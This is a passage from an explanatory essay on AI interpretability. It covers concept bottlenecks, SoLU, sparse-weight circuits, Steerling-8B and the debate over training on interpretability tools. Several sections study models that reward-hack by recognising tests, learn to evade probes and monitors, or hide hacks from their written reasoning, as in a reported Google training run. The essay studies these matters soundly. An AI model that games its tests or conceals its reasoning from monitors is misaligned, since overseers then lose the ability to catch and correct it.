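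The scores can also carry information about things other than the concepts they are named after, a problem known as concept leakage. Suppose swelling helps to predict severity but isn't on the list of concepts. The network could give a knee without spurs a spur score of 0 if the knee is not swollen and 0.2 if it is. Both scores look like "no spur" to a person, but the second part of the network can learn to treat 0.2 as a sign of swelling. With squared errors, this adds only λ × 0.04 to the training loss, and a better final answer may reduce the loss by more than that. A radiologist who rounded the 0.2 down to 0 would unknowingly delete the information about swelling.

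The bird results suggest how much a network can gain by adjusting its concepts. In a third version of the training, the second part learned from the first part's finished scores, so it could adapt to their mistakes but not change them. This model still got the species wrong 24.3% of the time. The error fell to 19.9% only when training on the final task could also change the concepts. Some of that change may be a harmless refinement, but the usual check of the attributes' accuracy would not reveal a leak, because the jointly trained model's attributes were if anything slightly more accurate. Training the two parts separately prevents the second part from learning such a code, but the model makes more mistakes.

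### Neurons with one meaning

Concept bottlenecks depend on a list that somebody wrote beforehand. Another approach lets the network choose its own concepts but encourages it to keep each one in a single neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to do this by changing one formula, the activation function that a neuron applies after adding up its inputs. Their version is

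SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of totals for a whole layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to 1, with by far the largest shares going to the largest totals. Each neuron then multiplies its total by its share, so a large total in one neuron shrinks the outputs of the others. If one neuron carries a feature alone, the list (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is nearly unchanged. If four neurons share the feature equally, (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and each neuron loses three quarters of its total.

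On its own, the change made neurons much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. This is expected if networks rely on superposition, because a network that can't pack features together has room for fewer of them. The researchers then added LayerNorm, a standard step that shifts and rescales a layer's numbers to a fixed average and spread. This eliminated the performance loss, even in a model with 50 billion parameters.

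But LayerNorm can also restore what SoLU suppressed. SoLU shrinks the spread-out pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) to about (0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06), and LayerNorm turns it back into (1, −1, 1, −1). Elhage and colleagues believe this is at least part of why performance recovered. The network could represent some features in strongly active neurons that are easy to interpret, and others in small activations, where they would be even harder to find.

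To measure the benefit, three of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from each model without knowing which kind of model they came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest, the share rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons, which could easily be chance. The larger model's neurons may have represented subtler ideas that take longer to recognise, or SoLU may simply work less well at that size.

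Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the measure because a neuron can have one meaning when it fires strongly and several when it fires weakly, and training with SoLU favors this pattern. The models still helped them find things they had missed before, including separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans.

Ordinary neurons may also be easier to understand than researchers thought in 2022. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAE features do. This fits Cammarata's recent estimate that most neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning.

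### Networks with few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, changed the connections between neurons instead. At OpenAI, they trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually lowering the number kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, the network cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons, and a person can trace where each neuron's inputs come from.

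The team then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two continuations of a piece of code. To find the circuit for a task, they gave a switch to each node, meaning each neuron and each channel through which layers pass numbers to each other. Switching off a node freezes it at its average value over the training data. They then trained only the switches, aiming to leave as few nodes on as possible while the model still did the task well. The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

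One task is to close a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections and works in two steps:

1. An early layer reads the opening mark. One neuron becomes positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a quotation has begun. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
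2. When the model reaches the end of the string, an attention head looks back through the text. Attention heads move information between tokens by comparing a "query" at the current token with a "key" at each earlier one, then copying a "value" from those that match. This head uses the detector as its key and the type as its value. It therefore finds the opening mark and copies its type, and the sign of the copied number determines which mark the model writes.

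When Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and an ordinary model with the same overall loss on code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given level of task performance. Switching off everything outside a circuit preserved the model's task performance, while switching off only the circuit made it much worse.

The explanation of a second circuit passed a harder test. To decide whether a list in Python is nested inside another list, the model detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text. This method should fail on long text because the average shrinks as the text grows. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, even when the whole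 network was running rather than just the circuit. Such lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

The researchers hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day to interpret. For another task, which requires remembering whether a variable holds a set or a string, they could describe only part of the computation clearly.

### Are the small circuits real?

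A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the work with two-layer models trained on children's stories. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports that sparse models did usually have smaller circuits and that these looked understandable, but that some did not describe what the model was doing.

In one test, the researcher invented a nonsensical task. If a sentence began with a girl, as in "when rita went to the woods", the correct next word was "when", and if it began with a boy, the correct next word was "is". No model would have learned this rule from stories, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. A circuit for the sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. Pruning can apparently build a new mechanism from pieces of the network as well as uncover an existing one.

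Pruning also changed the meaning of individual nodes. One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one. In a different task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The examples used for pruning always had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the pruned circuits did this and failed completely when both people had the same gender. The full model answered 81% of those cases correctly.

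This replication set discarded nodes to zero instead of their average value, which gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. Its results are evidence against the pruning method, but they don't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. One researcher who had met the same problem elsewhere suggested a stricter test, which switches some of the discarded nodes back on in whichever combination does the most damage. A circuit that explains the behaviour should still work under this test. The account of nested lists has other support, because it correctly predicted a mistake by the unpruned model. The 16-fold difference in size is less certain because it depends on the pruning.

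### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest at multiplying large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks without saving much work. Many neurons also become inactive during training. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce the extra computation but think such networks are unlikely ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

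Companies are unlikely to pay a hundred times more for a chatbot just because people can understand it. So the researchers propose using sparse models to learn about the ordinary models that companies release.

One way is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations before each layer's main steps. Training rewards the pair for behaving like the ordinary model even when a run starts in one network and finishes in the other. Researchers can then find a meaningful node in the sparse model, change it, and use a bridge to transfer the change to the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues did this with a node that recorded the type of quotation mark, and the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model treat a line of code as one that ends in a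 colon, had a weaker effect. These results show that the translation can work, but they are weak evidence about large models because both networks had only four layers.

The second proposal is to make only part of a model sparse, or to build a sparse counterpart for only a narrow range of its behaviour, such as deception or refusal. This would take far less work than explaining everything the model does. But someone must first choose which text is relevant to deception, and the model's reasons for deceiving may depend on knowledge that the chosen text doesn't cover.

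Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* proposes a longer route. If researchers fully understood a model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, they might find patterns that let them build an understandable GPT-2 with fewer resources. Gao and colleagues hope to continue up to the level of GPT-3 and use the recurring patterns to guide what they look for in the strongest models. This depends on sparse and ordinary networks solving problems in the same way. There is a little evidence that they do, since mostly the same words are hard for both to predict, and long lists can mislead both.

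### A language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has taken concept bottlenecks much further. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, that can trace each token it writes to concepts people can understand. The model has more than 100,000 concepts, and people could not have labelled enough text to cover them, so a classifier tagged about 11 billion passages with the concepts they contain.

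*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains the design. Most of the model is a fairly ordinary network, apart from filling in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always writing from left to right. Just before it chooses a token, it has to rewrite its final activation as a sum:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, comes from the known concepts, each of which has its own direction. The second, û, comes from a much larger set of unknown concepts, which the model learns for itself and nobody has named. The last part, ε, is whatever remains. During training, the developers sometimes removed ε at random so that the model would not rely on it. They also penalised overlap between the known and unknown concepts.

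The last step is linear, so the model's score for any token is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions. For example, the word "beach" might receive 2.0 from known concepts such as travel and the sea, 1.5 from unknown ones and 0.5 from the remainder, for a total of 4.0. This calculation is part of the network, whereas an SAE approximates a finished network, so the design meets Rudin's main objection, at least for the last step.

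A critic, in a forum post also called *Steerling-8B*, points out that only the final activations pass through the concepts. The critic worries that the model could look interpretable while the named concepts have no real effect on its decisions. The sum rules out the simplest version of this, because changing a concept's strength does change the scores. But the sum explains only what happens after most of the computation is done. If the concept "deception" were active, the sum would show how much it favoured each word, but not why it became active, which would depend on dozens of opaque layers underneath. By the developers' measure, known and unknown concepts together account for about 88% of each prediction, but a fault that nobody thought to name could be among the unknown ones.

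According to the announcement, developers could replace thousands of safety examples by turning concepts up or down, but a concept with a name and a direction is still not a reliable control. At first, when the model's developers added a concept's direction, about a third of the less common concepts never became active, no matter how strongly they added it. After they trained the model to respond, it expressed the chosen concept more strongly, with an average score of 1.25 out of 2, and the text scored 1.06 out of 2 for quality. Asking for the concept in the prompt, which they had tried on an earlier version, gave 0.91 for the concept and 1.59 for quality.

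On standard tests, Steerling-8B does better than some older models of about its size and much worse than others. The two columns use different sets of tests, so they can't show whether a model improved with instruction training:

| Model | Base model, average score | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
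| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other base models used between two and 16 times as much computation, and Steerling-8B saw little mathematics or code for most of its training, so the table does not isolate how the concepts affect performance. The developers tested this more directly by training pairs of smaller models with and without the concept layer. The layer made performance slightly worse, and the gap did not grow as the models used more computation. Named concepts explain far less of the network than sparse weights do, but if this result holds for larger models, they sacrifice far less performance for a given amount of computation.

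### Do readable parts make a readable whole?

Interpretability researchers usually check small pieces of a network, such as a neuron or a circuit for one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models, while the zero weights need no explanation. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each, so explaining every weight might still not explain how the model behaves.

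Explaining everything a circuit's components do means tracing many more connections than the circuit itself uses. The main components of the circuit for quotation marks have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine of them, and the other 32 matter for other kinds of text. For nested lists, six channels have 283 connections. Gao acknowledges in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that neurons and connections picked at random are generally much harder to understand than those in the circuits his team isolated.

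Rudin considers a model fully transparent if people understand how all its variables work together, and she notes that a person can keep only about seven things in mind at once. A model made of three rules about rearrest meets that standard, but Steerling-8B uses up to 160 concepts to choose a single token, even after its developers limited the number. One reader of Gao's essay doubted that anyone could meet such a standard for a large model, because being certain about one part would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else.

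In a comment on leogao's (2025) forum post about the sparse models, AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to something like the goals and principles a model uses to make important decisions, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues accept that circuits for complicated behaviour would be enormous, and hope that AI systems could help to read them. They also acknowledge that capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description.

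Readable parts can still be useful. Gao and colleagues needed only a handful of channels to predict that their model would fail on long lists, though they could not have used those channels to predict whether it would fail in unrelated ways.

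## Can training make a model transparent, or reward it for how it thinks?

Sparse weights and concept layers change how engineers build a network. Researchers also hoped to keep the network ordinary and change what training rewards. Developers usually score a model's outputs. In 2018, Olah and his colleagues suggested that if developers could also score the process that produces them, they might train a model to do the right things for the right reasons.

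Suppose a model is trained to fix bugs in software and earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests. It can fix the bug, or it can exploit the reward, which is called reward hacking, by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. If both programs pass, they earn the same reward, but a tool that reads the model's activations might tell them apart. Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, suggests that some things may be easier to specify through a model's internals than through its behaviour, such as whether it acted for the right reasons or behaved well only because it knew it was being watched.

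A related aim is to reward models for being transparent. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* suggests that this could steer training away from models that nobody can understand, and make each stage of training easier for a supervisor to check. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* includes Tao Lin's proposal to penalise a model according to the length of the shortest explanation of its behaviour. That would require a reliable way to find such explanations, but current tools explain only part of what a model does.

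### A penalty with two solutions

The simplest form of process feedback adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_task + λ D(h)

L_task measures how badly the model does its task. D(h) is a detector's reading of the activations h, such as a probe's score for deception, and λ sets how much that reading counts.

A network can lower D(h) by dropping the unwanted computation, or by representing it somewhere the detector does not look. The formula rewards both equally. Suppose that cheating on the software tests gives a task loss of 0.2, honest work gives 0.5, and λ is 0.2 (the numbers are invented):

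| What the model does | Task loss | Detector reading | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats, and the detector sees it | 0.2 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Works honestly | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cheats where the detector does not look | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The penalty makes visible cheating the worst option, as intended, but hidden cheating has the lowest loss. A larger λ doesn't help. With λ = 2, the total for visible cheating rises to 6.2 and the other two don't change.

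This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A low reading on the detector is some evidence of honest work if nobody has trained the network on it. Training on the detector favours low readings however the network achieves them, so they can lose their value as evidence.

Nanda's 2022 list distinguished two hopes for putting an interpretability tool into the training objective. The ambitious hope was that no model could game the tool. The weaker one was that gaming it would be possible but hard enough to tilt training towards aligned ways of thinking. In the example, suppose hiding takes up part of the network and adds 0.4 to the task loss. Hidden cheating then has a total loss of 0.6, so training favours honest work, which has a loss of 0.5. The detector can be imperfect, but hiding must add more to the loss than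 the 0.3 that cheating saves. The amount hiding adds may differ between models and could fall as they become more capable.

The same problem arises when the detector monitors actions instead of activations. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) considers an agent that earns a reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule adds G to the reward, the monitor detects it with probability p, and the penalty is F, then breaking the rule increases the expected reward whenever G is greater than pF. With G = 2 and F = 10, this happens when the monitor detects fewer than one violation in five.

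Further training can raise the agent's reward by lowering p, so it may make the agent less safe. Baum argues that such incentives can also favour motivated reasoning, even if the reward isn't calculated from the reasoning. Separate alignment training may not be enough to correct this, because an agent that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to respect the rules in only one of them. This analysis covers only what the incentives favour, and experiments would be needed to measure how often training produces these solutions.

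### Save the tool for the end, or use it from the start?

This risk divided Nanda's discussion group in 2022, when he wanted to save the tools for a final check and others wanted to use them during training. He compared the model to himself with sophisticated aliens reading his mind, because he would have no idea how to think deceptive thoughts without their noticing. Putting a detector into the loss provides the feedback the model would otherwise lack, and gradient descent can then move the network towards a representation the detector misses, even if the model doesn't know it is being read.

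The example can also illustrate the other side's argument, that a skilled deceiver has to develop from a clumsy one that the tool can catch. A model that starts out honest, with a loss of 0.5, would have to pass through visible cheating at 0.8 before reaching hidden cheating at 0.2. Gradient descent avoids steps that increase the loss, so it would not take this path. The argument fails if another path leads from honest work to hidden cheating without setting off the detector, and one may exist because a large network can change in a vast number of directions.

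The 2022 list also included a compromise in which developers audit a training run in progress without using the result to update the weights. If the run looked misaligned, they would stop it before they had spent much on it and start again with another method or different random initial weights. This still selects for models that pass the audit, but only weakly. Choosing one run out of eight gives at most three bits of selection (2³ = 8), whereas a penalty in the loss affects every update.

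The argument against training on interpretability tools later became almost a taboo. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, a 2026 essay by Steven Byrnes, quotes the two best-known statements of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz called training on these tools "the Most Forbidden Technique", because developers need them to detect when a model is misbehaving.

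Nanda had been sceptical of using interpretability tools in training, but by February 2026 he was defending research on it. He did not know whether developers of the most advanced models should ever adopt it, but he pointed out that all training pushes a model towards an imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers train on a model's actions, avoid training on its written reasoning and mostly haven't tried training on its internals. He saw no fundamental reason to treat these differently, and thought that whether to do so depended on facts that nobody had yet established.

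A critic replied in the comments that developers who train only on behaviour can still check the chain of thought, and then the activations. If they train on the activations and the bad behaviour disappears, they have nothing deeper left to check. The critic also expected companies to use any method that worked well unless somebody had shown that it taught models to hide, and thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side.

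Nanda answered that there are many ways to use a model's internals, so training might spoil one probe but leave other kinds of probe, or probes for other concepts, working. He also doubted that interpretability was yet good enough as a final check for its loss to matter much. He trusted no existing lie detector, and he considered the interpretability results in Anthropic's system cards experimental. That last point has weakened since he wrote. By November 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability tools on every test conversation in its audit, so damage to them would now do more harm.

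### Changing what the model learns from its data

Some methods use a model's internals during training without scoring the model on them. They suit cases where a model can fit the training data in either a good way or a bad way. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model can fit examples of insecure code either by learning to write such code or by becoming generally malicious.

Concept ablation fine-tuning removes unwanted concepts from a model's activations while the model learns. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced it in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025). They look for directions in the activations that fine-tuning might draw on, inspect the texts that activate each direction, and select the directions that represent unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, they remove each unwanted direction, a unit vector u, from the activation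 h by replacing h with h − (h·u)u.

Later layers then receive nothing along u, so strengthening the concept at that point cannot improve the model's answers. The gradient passed back to earlier layers also has no component along u. If g is the gradient at the altered activation, the earlier layers receive g − (g·u)u. For example, if u = (1, 0) and g = (0.6, −0.8), they receive (0, −0.8). After fine-tuning, the researchers run the model without the ablation. In their tests on emergent misalignment, the method reduced misaligned answers about tenfold with the same training data, and the model still did well on the task it was learning.

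In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues described preventative steering, which adds the unwanted concept during training instead. They found directions for traits such as evil, flattery and making things up by comparing a model's activations when it was instructed to show the trait and when it was instructed to show the opposite. They then added a trait's direction to the activations while fine-tuning on data that would normally bring out that trait, and stopped adding it after training.

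A small example shows why this counterintuitive method could help. Suppose fitting the flawed training answers requires a reading of 4 along the "evil" direction, and the original model's reading is 1. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until the reading reaches 4. If the researchers add the missing 3 themselves during training, fine-tuning needs to change the weights much less, and when they stop adding the 3 after training, the reading falls back to about 1. In tests on two small open models, this method limited the growth of the traits. It also preserved general ability better than steering against the trait after training.

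Neither method rewards a low reading on a detector, but the training data can still push the model to get around them. Nanda, who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning and thinks it "seems to somewhat work", describes gradient descent as taking the path of least resistance. If the model can only do well on the task by breaking the intervention, the intervention has to be very robust. If there is another good solution, the intervention only has to be harder to break than that solution is to learn. So these methods look better suited to stopping narrow bad data from making a model broadly malicious than to stopping a model from cheating on tests when cheating helps it pass.

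The interpretability company Goodfire wants to make such choices for each training example. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) illustrates the idea with a text in which a model does mathematics while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics and also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. To separate these lessons, Goodfire calculates, for each SAE feature i,

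aᵢ = average over tokens of zᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here zᵢ is the feature's strength, dᵢ is its direction, and g is the gradient at that token. The result estimates how much the example would affect that feature. The analysis found features for pirate speech and mathematics. It also found features for encouraging language and for phrases beginning with "So", which nobody meant to teach.

Goodfire would like a model to learn the mathematics in its training data but not the pirate speech. Eventually, a language model could use a written set of principles to decide what to keep from each example. Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient does not work, because training still rewards pirate speech and the model learns to produce it another way. Goodfire reports that other algorithms succeed, and sums up its approach as "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that calculates the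 gradient). It admits that a developer could solve the pirate problem without interpretability, for instance by collecting answers to the same questions with and without pirate speech. Its method would be more useful where developers don't know what unwanted behavior a model could learn from their data.

Goodfire also has money at stake. It sells interpretability work to other companies, and The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire had just raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. *goodfire and training on interpretability* (Benson, 2026) accepted that selecting parts of a gradient is structurally different from penalising bad thoughts, but Benson did not know whether the difference was enough. A commenter on the post thought it was not, arguing that the method would be safe only if people could identify and correctly interpret every component of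 the gradient. Since they can't, the commenter argued, training pressure would move into the components they do not understand.

That condition seems too strict for the pirate example, where the model can easily write plain mathematical prose instead and gains little from keeping the accent. The objection is more serious when the unwanted behaviour earns reward. SAEs also miss many features, especially rare ones, so a list of what an example teaches may leave out the lesson a developer most wants to reject.

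### Rewards read from features

In February 2026 Goodfire published *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that does use internal readings as a reward. The researchers wanted to reduce hallucinations, the false claims that language models present as fact. Checking such claims usually takes a capable model with a search engine, which is too expensive to do throughout training. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is doubtful, even when the model can't express that doubt reliably. A probe that reads this information takes very little compute to run.

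The team gave Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT questions from a set of about 20,000 that call for long factual answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the claims in Gemma's answers and checked them on the web. The team then trained probes on the original Gemma's activations to imitate these judgements. Training and correction proceeded in four steps:

1. One probe locates the separate claims in an answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
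2. When a claim looks doubtful, the model being trained has to maintain, retract or correct it in a separate exchange.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response. Probes on the frozen copy's activations estimate whether a retraction or correction has fixed the problem.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward multiplies the probe's estimate by scores for legibility and relevance, so a garbled correction earns little.

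The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model and did about as well on standard tests. The probes cost about a ninetieth as much per rewarded response as the stronger model's checks. However, training accounts for only part of the 58%. In the best version, the model wrote 32 candidate responses to each doubtful claim and the probes selected one. Out of every 100 hallucinations by the original model, training itself prevented about 10. The system also inserted corrections into the answer as the model wrote it. This prevented another 35 by making later claims more accurate, and the corrections themselves fixed a further 13.

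Prasad and colleagues also ran the original Gemma with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but without the new training, and got a reduction of roughly 31%. So more than half of the headline reduction may come from using probes as monitors, which does not involve training on them.

The experiment is also a weak test of the worry that models will learn to hide from probes. The probes read a frozen copy of Gemma, so the reward doesn't directly use the activations of the model being trained. That model can increase its reward only by writing text that the frozen copy represents as a good correction. The reward therefore works much like an ordinary reward model that scores text, and it measures how well the model corrects a claim instead of why the model made it. The model might still learn to write corrections that mislead the frozen copy, but training puts little pressure on it to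 rearrange its own representations.

Goodfire reports, to its surprise, that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It acknowledges that the naive method, in which gradients flow through a probe on the model itself, teaches the model to fool the probe. The result with the frozen copy is encouraging evidence for a reward based on factual accuracy. A probe for deception might work less well, because deception involves concealment.

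Researchers disagree about how much danger remains when a probe supplies a reward but no gradient. Nanda is less worried by this than by training with gradients through the probe, since the model gets no direct information about how to change the probe's reading. One commenter on his essay guessed the opposite, because gradients through a probe would probably defeat only that probe, whereas a model that learned from rewards might find a more general way to avoid detection. Nanda replied that ordinary reward models are much like probes attached to a network's final layer, and that developers have used them without serious harm to interpretability. He still wanted experiments to settle how easily a probe breaks.

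Nanda is more concerned about methods that retrain the probe periodically during training. They may control the behaviour better, but he expects them to push the model towards being hard to probe at all. He listed several questions for experiments, including whether a new probe would work on a model trained against an old one and whether other tools, such as activation oracles, would still work. He expected companies to be slow to use any of this on their most advanced models because it would complicate their training systems. A commenter with experience of such systems thought the changes would take a few days at most.

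Goodfire proposes using different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, because they have to run constantly. The final check happens once, so it can use slower tools, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. Using different tools helps only if they fail in different ways. Goodfire acknowledges that many of its tools rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent things, which limits how independent the final check could be.

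Byrnes agrees that straightforward training on interpretability is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but he thinks it may work in a different kind of learning system. He argues that human brains do something like it safely enough to be worth studying. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside its learned model of the world.

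Byrnes's explanation is that the brain stores beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change to predict the world better, and rewards change only desires. The reward system reads beliefs but can't directly reshape them, so it creates no direct pressure to make them unreadable. Language models don't have this division, but one reader suggested confining the updates from an interpretability reward to the parameters responsible for desires, while admitting that such parameters might not exist.

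About a week into the discussion, Byrnes added a correction. If the system already has a deceptive plan that happens not to trigger the alarm, and carries it out by chance, the reward will make the system repeat it. Separating beliefs from desires prevents rewards from directly creating such a plan, but not from favouring one that already exists. He also doubts that the arrangement is very robust in people, who often avoid thoughts that make them feel bad.

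### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

The clearest evidence from a company's own training is about text rather than activations. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally reached the model's chain of thought. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite it in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why the company does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

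Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026) quotes the main figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, features of the solutions that usually indicate reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working.

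If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. About 11 of the original 100 were silent, compared with 46 of the 126, so silent hacks became roughly four times as common. The number of hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Since the hacking itself did not decline, most of the drop in hacking vocabulary came from a change in what the model wrote.

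Google also looked at a comparable run from after it had removed the penalty's access to the reasoning. In that run, hacking-related vocabulary stayed roughly constant, which suggests that direct pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

Losing this information matters because written reasoning has been so useful. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI reported that GPT-4o, simply instructed to look for reward hacking, was very effective when it could read another model's reasoning, and did much better than a monitor that saw only that model's actions and outputs. Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google now avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. He thinks current practices of this kind have not applied enough pressure to seriously damage monitoring, but that monitoring is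 becoming harder for other reasons, possibly including indirect pressure.

Google's run shows the two solutions of the penalty formula in practice, but with words in place of activations, so it is weaker evidence about how a penalty on activations would turn out. Reinforcement learning directly adjusts the probability of each word in the reasoning, and a model can often act on a thought without writing it down. Activations carry the computation itself, so a network that removes a representation has to replace whatever depended on it. That may make hiding harder, as the weaker hope from 2022 requires. But anyone can notice that a model has stopped mentioning its shortcuts by comparing its reasoning with its code. A change in how a network represents something would be harder to notice, because researchers have no plain text to compare it with.

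Training can make a model more transparent if what it learns is written as text. A commenter on Byrnes's essay described a method from *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, in which an automated process improves a model by rewriting its instructions without changing its weights. Researchers then read the instructions to see what the process has learned, and can delete anything they dislike or change the training setup and start again. The instructions have to be clear enough for the model to follow, and nobody scores them for looking innocent, so training doesn't reward disguising them. The commenter expects this to work as long as the instructions stay in English that people understand as well as the model does, which may not hold for much more capable models.

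## Does what we learn about today's models hold for later ones?

Interpreting a small circuit can take a day, and AI companies replace their models every few months. The work would be far more useful if an explanation of one model also applied to the next. In 2022, Nanda hoped for something like scientific laws of how networks change with scale, and researchers already had an example of such a law.

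Scaling laws relate a language model's loss to the resources used to train it. The loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A typical law has the form L = aC^(−α), where C is the amount of computation and a and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, whatever the initial value of C. Developers can fit the formula to small models and estimate the loss of a large one before training it.

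Nobody can work out a model's abilities from its loss alone. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for the company's recent models, all on the same text. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 was as uncertain on average as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, GPT-4 among 2.5, and the recent models among 2.2 or fewer. Over these small drops in loss, the models went from fluent conversation to productive written reasoning and then to powerful abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. According to the essay, it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. Interpretability could help to predict this if researchers found regularities inside networks that held as reliably as the loss curve.

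### What might carry over

Researchers cannot directly copy a finding from one model to another. A linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so it cannot run on a model with longer activations. Even models of the same size usually store the same feature along different directions, because their training started from different random weights. When researchers say two models share a feature, they mean it responds to the same things and has the same effects in both.

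Later models might share features and circuits with earlier ones in this looser sense, or the details might change while general principles, such as superposition, still hold. If only the methods carry over, researchers will have to repeat the work for every model. Some tools would need little extra work, since the prompts that Google DeepMind used to train its probes for harmful intent can train probes for the next model too. Repeating the work would be much harder for circuits that each take a day to work out, or for sparse autoencoders with millions of features to label.

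Some principles learned from earlier models have held up better than others. The idea that features correspond to directions came from work on an image classifier in 2020, and in 2026 Anthropic could still change the behaviour of Claude Mythos Preview by adding directions to its activations. Researchers are less sure how much superposition matters, because Cammarata and others now find single neurons in language models easier to interpret than most people expected in 2022.

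Methods do not always carry over either. OpenAI found the toxic persona in GPT-4o by ranking features according to how much their activation rose, but a similar comparison failed after the much longer training of Claude Mythos Preview.

### Olah's curve

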